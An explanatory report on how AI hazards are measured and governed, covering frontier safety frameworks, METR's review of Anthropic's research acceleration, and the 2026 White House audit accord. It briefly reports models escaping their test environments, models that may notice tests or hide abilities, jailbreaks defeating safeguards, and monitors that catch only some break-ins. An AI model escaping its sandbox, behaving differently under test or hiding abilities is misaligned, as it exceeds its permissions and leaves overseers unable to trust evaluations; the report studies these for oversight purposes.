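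Testing a model's answers measures only part of the harm from misinformation. A tester can check from the answers alone whether the model's statements are true. Finding out whether people believe the false ones takes an experiment with people, and finding out how far the false ones spread takes a study of the media and websites that carry them. A "misinformation score" based only on the first check would leave out most of the harm. Tests for biological misuse are also incomplete. An exam tests what the model knows and a laboratory trial tests what a person can do with it, but neither shows whether anyone with bad intentions would try.

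The second habit is feedback. After the rollout of covid vaccines, reports to an American database of side effects helped reveal heart inflammation in young men, and officials changed their advice on doses. An AI equivalent would compare each test's predictions with later incidents, keep the tests that predicted well, and repair or drop the others. This is Chang's epistemic iteration, and it needs honest incident reports. Bengio and colleagues say a lack of incident reporting and monitoring still makes it hard to judge how well companies' precautions work.

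Institutions need money to test AI models. In 2022, running one broad set of tests once on 30 models cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and took 20,000 hours on specialised chips for the open ones. Laboratory trials also need participants, staff and months of work.

The measurement network has so far concentrated on an easier part of the problem. Its July guide covers existing automated tests but leaves out uplift studies, most tests of AI agents, tests of how models tend to behave, attacks on safeguards, and the interpretation of results. A tester can therefore follow the guide perfectly and produce a reliable number without learning what it implies for safety. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* shows that these omissions partly reflect disagreement within the network. At a meeting in 2025, members agreed on clear aims, repeatable methods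 and reporting uncertainty, but not on whether an evaluation should start from a "risk model", meaning a theory of how the thing being measured could lead to harm, or on how to test a complete AI system instead of the model inside it.

### Is the field maturing or falling behind?

There is a good case that AI evaluation is maturing. In a few years it has gained government laboratories, shared software, a ten-member network and written advice on mistakes that used to be common. Hong and colleagues registered their trial in advance, did not tell the people judging the samples which group each came from, and published a result that did not meet their expectations. New cyber tests arrived soon after the old ones had saturated. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to be reproducible and valid inside and outside the test. Radiology had none of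 this thirty years after Röntgen discovered X-rays, when doctors still measured doses by the change in skin colour.

The case that measurement is falling behind is based on the difficulty of testing AI models. Bengio and colleagues, whose report had guidance from more than 100 experts, concluded that reliable testing before release became harder during 2025. In September, Osborne and Barez (2026) called the need for better measurement tools urgent in *Flying blind into the AI age*. In October, UK AISI wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices for managing its risks. Many of these people work on measurement and have an interest in saying it needs more support. But UK AISI based its warning about monitoring on its own repeated tests, and companies and governments rarely gain from announcing that their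 methods are getting weaker.

Most of the progress has made scores more reliable, through better records and more careful statistics. The trouble is mostly in interpreting them, since even a reliable score can mislead if the model behaves differently outside the test. Scores could therefore become more reliable but worse at predicting harm. The evidence from 2026 suggests that this is happening for misbehaviour by AI agents. For hacking and biology it is harder to tell, because the link between scores and harm was never strong enough to show whether it has weakened.

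### AI beside the earlier cases

| Step | AI evaluation in late 2026 | Closest earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the hazard | Good when a model displays the ability, poor when it doesn't | Animal tests of food additives, where a small study can miss harm |
| Define a quantity | Many scores and no agreed unit | Nanomaterials, with a choice of mass, surface or number |
| Measure it repeatably | Often good in one laboratory, improving between laboratories | X-rays shortly before national laboratories compared their roentgens |
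| Link it to harm | One large trial for biology, mostly inference for hacking | Severity scores for software flaws |
| Check results in real use | Weak, and getting harder for AI agents | Diesel cars before on-road tests |

One advantage of testing AI over testing rats, cars or gas fields is that a model can be copied exactly. Two laboratories can therefore test identical copies and compare their records line by line. If their results differ, they can usually find out why, which is one reason for optimism about the third step.

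The main difficulty in measuring AI's hazards is that the models keep changing. X-rays had the same effect on the body in 1934 as in 1896, so each new study of radiologists added to the earlier ones. Researchers can learn much less about a late-2026 model from a trial of mid-2025 models, so they have to establish the link to harm again, at least in part, for each generation. Cybersecurity is the closest comparison, because attackers change their methods.

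Radiologists could also count the people radiation had harmed, and genetic engineers could contain the hazard while they waited for evidence. Nobody can ethically run the experiment needed to link an AI model's score on biology tests to deaths, and developers release new models long before a trial like Hong's could produce results about them.

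## What have AI companies done when their tests gave no clear answer?

AI companies have to decide how to handle a new model months before a laboratory trial could measure how dangerous it is. Since 2023, the leading companies have described how they would make that decision in frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic's policy is the best-documented case. The company has published nine versions with a log of the changes, outsiders have reviewed some of its evidence, and Holden Karnofsky, the employee who led the 2026 rewrite, has explained at length what he thinks went wrong.

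### The if-then policy of 2023

Anthropic made conditional promises in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. If a model crossed a capability threshold, the company would protect it with a stricter set of safeguards, and it called each set an AI Safety Level (ASL). If it couldn't get the safeguards ready before reaching the next level, it would pause. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them once it knew more about such models.

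Safeguards take time to build, so to keep this promise a company has to know when a model is getting close to a threshold. Anthropic therefore wanted a safety margin, measured in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used to train a model with the efficiency of the training methods. If a model passed its tests, a model with six times the effective compute should still be below the threshold.

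The margin resembled the toxicologists' factor of 100, except that toxicologists apply theirs to a dose they have measured. Anthropic had no reliable way to predict what a model could do with six times the effective compute. In October 2024 it admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the margin. Some of its tests had also left out basic methods of drawing out a model's abilities, and it had finished one round three days late. Anthropic dropped the fixed margin because, according to the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large a margin should be.

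In the same revision, Anthropic began requiring itself to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold. Previously it had run tests chosen in advance and looked for signs of danger. American food law changed in a similar way in 1958, when companies became responsible for showing the FDA that a new additive was safe. Anthropic, however, judged its own case.

### The decision of May 2025

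In May 2025 Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 safeguards for its newest model, Claude Opus 4. Nobody had shown that the model could help a novice make a chemical or biological weapon, but Anthropic decided that it could no longer make a good enough case for leaving the safeguards off. The main safeguards were classifiers, AI models that read users' requests and the main model's answers and block material that could help someone make such a weapon. Anthropic also tightened protection of the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy.

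A rule like this can work even with poor tests because it mostly errs on the side of caution. If the tests can't show that a harmless model is safe, the company adds safeguards it didn't need, and the model refuses some biologists' innocent questions. These errors were tolerable because the safeguards were manageable. Anthropic later described the burden on its operations as reasonable.

Even so, on 14 May, shortly before the requirement took effect, Anthropic narrowed it so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with the skill and access to steal a model. It argued that the main danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a "jailbreak", a trick for getting past a model's safeguards, was more likely to cause this than a theft by one of a few employees. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic had an interest in making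 it, because it would otherwise have had to meet the stricter standard.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind do with an inconclusive test

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first. Under OpenAI's April 2025 version, an internal group of safety advisers reviews the test results. The group can find that a model has or hasn't reached a threshold, or ask for deeper testing, and the company's leaders make the final decision. That July, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, and applied its stronger biological safeguards, though it acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

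Google DeepMind sets an "alert threshold" below each level of ability it worries about, so that it has warning before a model reaches that level. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company investigates how close the model is to the level itself and plans a response. In August 2025, its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model reached the alert threshold for help with biological and similar weapons, and the company added safeguards while it investigated.

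Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all added safeguards in 2025 when their tests gave no clear answer, although their rules differed. Anthropic required an argument for safety, OpenAI relied on its advisers' judgement, and Google DeepMind used an early warning. An early warning gives a company time to do more tests, but if those are inconclusive too, the company's own leaders have to decide, as they do at Anthropic and OpenAI.

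In December 2025 researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scored the frameworks of twelve companies. The median score was 18 percent. A company that matched the best framework on every point would have scored a little over half, so most companies could have improved a lot by copying each other. They had the least to copy on risk analysis, which involves working out the size of a risk. The scores are based only on documents, and the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme also looked thorough on paper, so even a high score wouldn't show that a company follows its framework.

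### Version 3.0 and the end of the promise to pause

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, after finding its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Evaluation methods were not good enough to show whether some models had crossed them. Biology was its main example. The models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could not argue that the risk was low, but passing was not strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and newer models had appeared by the time such studies finished.

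The ambiguity undermined another purpose of the thresholds. Anthropic had hoped that reaching one would give it evidence to persuade governments and rival companies to act. A company that isn't sure whether its own model is dangerous can't make that case well. Meanwhile, governments had become more interested in competing over AI than in restricting it.

Anthropic also doubted that it could build the higher levels of safeguards, ASL-4 and ASL-5, on its own. RAND, an American research organisation, has said that security strong enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model is "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining the two levels so that it could easily comply, but rejected this because it would defeat the purpose of the policy.

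Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations are demanding. For example, the developer of one of the most capable models should be able to argue convincingly that even a government's spies or the developer's own chief executive could not use the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to meeting the recommendations alone.

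Anthropic publishes its own plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals, some with target dates, on which it grades itself. One goal was to build an internal system that did at least as well at finding jailbreaks as all the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing the system's findings with those of the outsiders between April and September. Such a comparison can be made without a unit of safety, but it shows only whether Anthropic got better at finding jailbreaks, not how many are left.

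The rewritten policy also requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, arguing for its view of the overall risk from its models. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes its case about misbehaving models in eight numbered claims, such as that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It also lists weaknesses in that case, including the possibility that models notice tests more often than the company believes. The chief executive and another senior employee decide whether the assessment is adequate.

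An argument can be harder to check than a test score, but reviewers can at least look for gaps in it. METR (2026) reviewed part of the February report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the small sample and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on other evidence and thought the report alone did not establish it.

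Anthropic still commits to delaying a highly capable model, if necessary, but only when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. Applying either condition would require Anthropic to measure its rivals' unreleased models or their safeguards, which is harder than measuring its own. It acknowledges that it will often lack the information. In other situations it may pause but doesn't have to.

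### Karnofsky's account

Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic in January 2025. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line between safe and dangerous models. A company first reaches a point where it can't show that a model is safe and later, perhaps much later, a point where it can convince others that a model is dangerous. Anthropic reached the first point for biological weapons in May 2025. More than nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

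A promise to pause is awkward when tests show neither safety nor danger. A company that pauses as soon as it can't show safety may stop for years over a danger it can't demonstrate to anyone else. Karnofsky expects that competitors would carry on and the public would see the pause as a false alarm. But if the company waits for convincing evidence of danger, it may already have imposed a serious risk on everyone.

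Karnofsky also describes how the old policy affected judgement inside Anthropic. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to have the required protection ready by then without halting or nearly halting development. Declaring that a threshold had been crossed could therefore have been extremely damaging to the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think anyone made an unreasonable decision as a result, though he is not a neutral judge of that.

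Anthropic set the threshold, ran the tests, interpreted them and would have borne the consequences of an unfavourable result, so a heavier penalty gives the company more reason to interpret a doubtful result in its own favour. In a trade association, by contrast, a larger penalty can make up for a weaker test because one organisation runs the test and another faces the penalty.

Karnofsky still believes the old policy forced Anthropic to build real safeguards. Blocking dangerous requests reliably takes work from many teams, including those who run the servers, handle customer complaints and deal with companies that resell the model. He thinks Anthropic would not have coordinated this work without a public commitment. His evidence is his own experience, since nobody can observe the same company without the policy. But the classifiers that block these requests do exist, and other companies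 have built similar ones.

Karnofsky is less sure that Anthropic chose the right targets. To meet the ASL-3 security standard, the company worked hard to limit how fast data can leave its systems, which makes a large model slow to steal. He considers this a reasonable bet but worries that routine security got too little attention. He also isn't certain that blocking jailbreaks on a narrow set of topics was worth all the effort. A company that can't measure a hazard also struggles to tell which safeguard reduces it most.

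### The critics' reply

Critics think that Anthropic loosened its promise when the promise would have begun to restrict it. Karnofsky's own account of the timing supports them. The company kept the commitment while the next safeguards were manageable, and withdrew it when it expected the following ones to require a pause. People outside a company gain little from a promise that the company keeps only while doing so is easy. Some critics also fear that other developers will see the change as permission to weaken their own policies.

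Karnofsky answers that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, especially if competitors made no similar commitments. He had argued for the change for about a year, and he thinks dropping the promise at the last possible moment would have set a worse example. He concedes that Anthropic gave people the impression it had bound itself, and he takes some of the blame.

Both accounts can be true. The old promise may have distorted the company's judgement, as Karnofsky argues, and removing it may still have taken away the main protection the public thought it had. Anthropic had been gradually moving away from fixed triggers since well before 2026, according to the change log. It dropped its prespecified tests and its six-fold margin in 2024. In March 2025 it gave up a commitment to define the tests for each new level before building models that needed the level below. Each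 change had a technical reason, usually that the measurement wasn't good enough, and each left more to the company's own judgement.

### When does AI research count as twice as fast?

The hardest threshold to measure has been the one for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic treats this as a danger in itself because faster research could bring all the other dangers before anyone can prepare for them. Version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the latest in early November, lists two ways to cross the threshold.

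A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also crosses it if it observes or expects AI abilities to improve at double the earlier rate, AI plausibly accounts for much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. For the earlier rate, Anthropic uses both the pace it would expect without significant AI help and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help.

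Doubling the rate has a precise meaning here. Suppose that in a normal year computing power grows 3-fold and training methods become 3 times as efficient. Effective compute then grows

3 × 3 = 9-fold.

Double the rate means two normal years of progress in one:

9 × 9 = 81-fold, not 18-fold.

In general, r times the normal rate gives a yearly growth of 9ʳ.

If computing power still grows only 3-fold, better methods have to supply the remaining 81 ÷ 3 = 27-fold gain. That is 3 × 3 × 3, or three normal years of progress on methods. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes the calculation further. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. In her simple model, progress on methods depends equally on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments:

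rate of progress on methods ∝ √(researchers' work × computing power).

With the same computing power, tripling the rate of progress takes nine times as much work. Cotra estimates that AI must multiply researchers' work by 4 to 9 to double overall progress, and perhaps by 10 once the easier discoveries run out. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times. The model is crude and the staff's figure is a self-assessment, so the agreement may be partly coincidence. Still, the calculation shows that doubling progress takes much more than doubling productivity.

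Anthropic's own wording in version 3.0 left this distinction unclear, so the company clarified in April 2026 that it meant progress. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if AI only offset a slowdown that had other causes. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In terms of the five steps of measurement, Anthropic was still defining the quantity while its models approached the threshold.

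### METR's assessment

On 5 November 2026, METR published an outside measurement of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks inside the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

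The main public evidence was an index that combines many tests into one scale. The last column here applies the 9-fold example to METR's figures:

| Estimate | Rate compared with before | Yearly growth if 9-fold is normal |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of what would not surprise METR | 1.3 | 17-fold |
| Index, with other developers' models included | 1.4 | 22-fold |
| Index, bottom of the 95% confidence interval | 1.5 | 27-fold |
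| Index, central estimate | 1.9 | 65-fold |
| Anthropic's threshold | 2 | 81-fold |
| Index, top of the 95% confidence interval | 2.8 | 470-fold |
| High end of what would not surprise METR | 3 | 729-fold |

Different ways of analysing the index gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the threshold lies well within that range. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure with other developers' models. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, in which case the company's progress sped up less than it seems. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to the tests than its rivals do.

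METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration but stressed how uncertain the guess was. Ideally, researchers would compare Anthropic with an identical company that did not use AI, but no such company exists.

Readers can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That worry is reasonable if the hazard is fast AI progress. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. But it warned that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have settled the question.

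*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case from August in which Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

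In the 9-fold example, 1.97 means 76-fold growth and 2 means 81-fold, a difference far too small for the index to detect. Anthropic's public statement was accurate about its central estimate, but could easily have led readers to think the company was comfortably below its threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not.

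### Crossing a threshold by expectation

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the documents for Anthropic's public share offering. On 26 October, the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold. This was its own judgment, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

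One day earlier, Anthropic had published its safety assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and judged that the model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

Letting expectations count makes sense because test scores show progress only after the research behind them has happened, so a company that waits for a clear trend will act late. But expectations are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements. Anthropic did not specify which models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected, and the material it withheld from METR's report included forecasts for future models. Informed people had also made poor forecasts. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had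 expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Anthropic declared the threshold crossed while the evidence was still ambiguous, which gives some support to Karnofsky's view that companies judge more honestly when the consequences are lighter. Crossing a threshold like this could have required a pause under the old policy, but under the new one it leads mainly to security projects, closer monitoring of the company's own AI development, tests of the models' behaviour, and outside review of any Risk Report that has important parts removed. But Anthropic had other reasons to be frank, since METR had published five days earlier and American companies can be sued for misleading investors in a share offering.

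On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Nine months earlier, the company had withdrawn its promise to pause under set conditions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he argued for slowing down and for a law that includes speed limits on AI that improves itself.

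Holding back a release keeps a new model away from the public, including criminals. The company can still use the model to speed up its own research, which is the hazard Anthropic had just declared. Anthropic had separately promised to publish proposals on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

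## What can an outside auditor check without an agreed measure?

METR could examine Anthropic's research only because Anthropic gave it access. In September 2026 six American AI companies promised to make outside checks routine, and in December they agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year. Nobody has settled how to measure most of the dangers that worry the public, so the value of these audits depends on what the companies ask the auditors to certify.

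### Three things an auditor can certify

An auditor can certify that a company followed its own procedure. Suppose a company's policy requires staff to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and a named executive to sign the results before release. The auditor reads the test logs, compares the dates and interviews the staff. She can do this without any of the five steps of measurement, as long as the procedure is clear enough for her to recognise a breach.

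An auditor can also certify that a safeguard passed a stated test. Suppose the policy requires a filter to block 99 percent of a set of 1,000 dangerous requests. Someone has to be able to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones, define the quantity (here, the share blocked) and get the same result twice. Those are the first three steps. They don't show how much protection the filter gives. If each new request has an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, someone who sends 100 of them will succeed at least once with probability

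1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63 percent.

To certify that the remaining risk is acceptable, the auditor also needs to know what harm a successful request would lead to and whether the test resembles real use. Even then, somebody has to decide how much harm to accept, because measurement can't settle that question.

| What the auditor certifies | Steps of measurement needed | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
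| The company followed its procedure | None, unless the procedure itself depends on a measurement | The procedure may be useless |
| A safeguard passed a stated test | Detect, define, measure repeatably | The test may have little to do with harm |
| The risk is acceptable | All five, plus a decision about how much harm to accept | People may disagree about that decision |

Under American professional standards, an accountant may give an opinion only against criteria that are relevant, objective, complete and measurable, so different accountants should reach reasonably consistent results. Without such criteria, an accountant can still run checks the client has agreed to and report the findings without an overall opinion. An AI auditor could do the same. A company hoping for a certificate of safety wouldn't get one, but readers of the report would know what the auditor had checked.

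### The accord of 29 September

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company must have four layers: controls that monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports.

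The outside auditor's job is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Since the company decides what it intends, this is mainly a check on procedure. A monitor designed to catch half of a model's attempted break-ins is operating as intended if it catches half.

One part of the accord goes further by requiring companies to ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways, a result that an auditor can sometimes check. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. A known break-in is good evidence that a control failed, but a lack of known break-ins is much weaker evidence that the controls work.

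Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, rightly objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would probably gain from stricter entry requirements. The accord also contains no thresholds or tests for auditors to apply, and it doesn't specify what they may see, which could include unreleased models, incident reports and model weights. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none.

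The accord also does not require anyone to publish the auditor's findings. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism either. Microsoft and Amazon have not signed the accord, so they can benefit from any public trust it earns without paying for an audit.

### Hiring the auditor before writing the standard

On 3 December the White House announced the first dates, which are quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. SpaceX, which owns xAI, now appears in its place.

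| By | Each company has agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce how it will introduce its controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

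The announcement also describes the auditor's job differently. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the controls work, but in December the companies agreed to hire one "to monitor model safety". If that means monitoring models every day, the auditor becomes one of the controls, and someone else has to check the auditor. If it means judging whether models are safe, the companies are asking for an opinion on risk, which requires measurements that nobody has.

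Auditors hired a month before the standards are due can start learning how the company works and can point out draft standards too vague to audit. But an auditor who helps write the standards will later be judging her own work. Until the standards exist, the company and the auditor also have to negotiate in a private contract what the audit will cover, so the company can leave out its worst problem and still receive a favourable report.

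A company may also shop around. Suppose, with invented numbers, that any competent firm has an 80 percent chance of finding a certain serious fault. A company that picks one firm at random has a 20 percent chance of escaping. If it can get preliminary opinions from three firms and hire the most lenient, and their opinions are independent, its chance of escaping rises to

1 − 0.8³ = 49 percent.

An agreed test would reduce this problem, because auditors who all use the same reliable test should mostly reach the same verdict. Large shops choose their own payment card assessors and food companies choose their own safety panels, but the card assessors work from a common list of requirements. The AI companies have promised "internal standards", which may mean six different lists, and favourable audits of the six companies would then be hard to compare.

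### The case for the accord

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said the companies want to give the public and their customers confidence that the technology works as intended, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). He called the accord a start that the whole industry could agree on. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wants much stronger rules, also called it "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility. Sacks also prefers the accord to an international agreement, which he doesn't expect to happen. Trump argued that the models are very complex and hard for outsiders to get into.

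Speed is probably the best argument for self-regulation. Congress is at an impasse, and the companies have promised to have auditors about three months after signing. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and acknowledged that writing the measures into law might eventually make sense. A company that has never let an outsider examine its controls will learn something from its first audit, even a narrow one.

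Critics object that the companies wrote the principles and will hire the auditors. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) quotes Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, who asked what other trillion-dollar industry "marks its own homework". The comparison is a little unfair, because companies also choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts. But the law requires financial audits, common standards define what counts as an error, and a regulator inspects the auditors. The accord provides none of these, which seems a more serious weakness than who pays the auditors.

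Some of this may come later. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the government's AI task force, may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation to write safety standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). It could resemble the nuclear industry's INPO, but INPO had the backing of a federal regulator that could shut down a reactor. The AI task force has warned companies that it will not tolerate late incident reports, but it discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Its 120-day window for deciding how the government should handle AI began on 15 October and ends around 12 February, after both of the companies' deadlines.

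### What companies disclosed about their 2023 promises

Seven AI companies had already made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023, on matters such as outside testing, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights. Nine more companies joined later.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the commitments down into a detailed rubric and scored all sixteen companies on public evidence that they had met each item. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent. On the security of model weights, the average was 17 percent and eleven companies scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54 percent (17 × 16 ÷ 5).

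These scores measure disclosure, so a company with excellent security that publishes nothing about it gets zero. Companies have a good reason to keep some security details from thieves. But two years after the first companies made this promise, the public couldn't tell from the disclosures whether most of the companies had kept it. Even without a new measure, an auditor could inspect a company's security in private and publish whether the company had done what it promised. The 2026 accord would be more useful if it required that finding to be published.

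### Laws that hold a company to its own framework

Several governments have turned part of self-regulation into a legal duty. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and New York's RAISE Act is similar. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a voluntary code of practice gives them one way to show that they comply.

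| | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents | $1 million per violation | In force since January |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, with 72 hours to report an incident | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Assess and reduce risks; signatories of the code also write a framework and send it to the EU's AI Office | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission able to enforce the Act's duties on these models since August |

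The full duties under SB 53 apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Those companies must describe how they use outside assessors, but they don't have to use any. The stricter EU code calls for independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception would be unnecessary if qualified evaluators were plentiful. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused but is still bound by the EU AI Act.

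*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on implementing SB 53, presents the law as a way to gather evidence. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and the government checks their claims. *Trust but Verify* acknowledges that California still needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate. Its contributors have varied experience in the field, and some have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the state agency that receives the incident reports.

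Because a broken promise can now lead to a fine, a law like SB 53 gives outsiders a reason to read a framework closely and companies a reason to promise less. A commitment to test a model "as appropriate" is almost impossible to break, so it is safer for a company than a precise commitment that is easy to break, such as testing every three months. SB 53 also lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

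Even a check on procedure can run into the measurement problem. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that the company was treating as highly capable at hacking. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against misbehaviour in such a model. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said it had meant the safeguards to apply only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, though it acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. It had no definitive test of that ability, so it relied on proxies, which suggested that the model lacked it. An auditor could easily confirm that OpenAI had run those tests, but would also have to judge whether they measured the ability well enough to decide whether OpenAI had followed its framework.

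A federal law could eventually require audits. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) has a section on independent verification, but it was only a discussion draft in June. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had made an earlier House report's AI proposals obsolete.

### A benchmark that outsiders cannot see

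The US government has begun to build its own measure of AI models' hacking ability. The White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, requires officials to develop classified tests of what models can do in cyberspace. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may ask the government whether a model qualifies and give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence.

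*Trump killed his own AI order* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI welcomed the order. The White House argued that overseeing every new model would harm innovation and free speech.

A secret test is harder to cheat than a public one, such as the driving cycle that Volkswagen's software recognised, because a developer can't train a model on questions it has never seen. Secrecy also helps keep criminals from copying methods that a realistic hacking test may contain. The government gets a result that doesn't depend on the developer's own tests, too.

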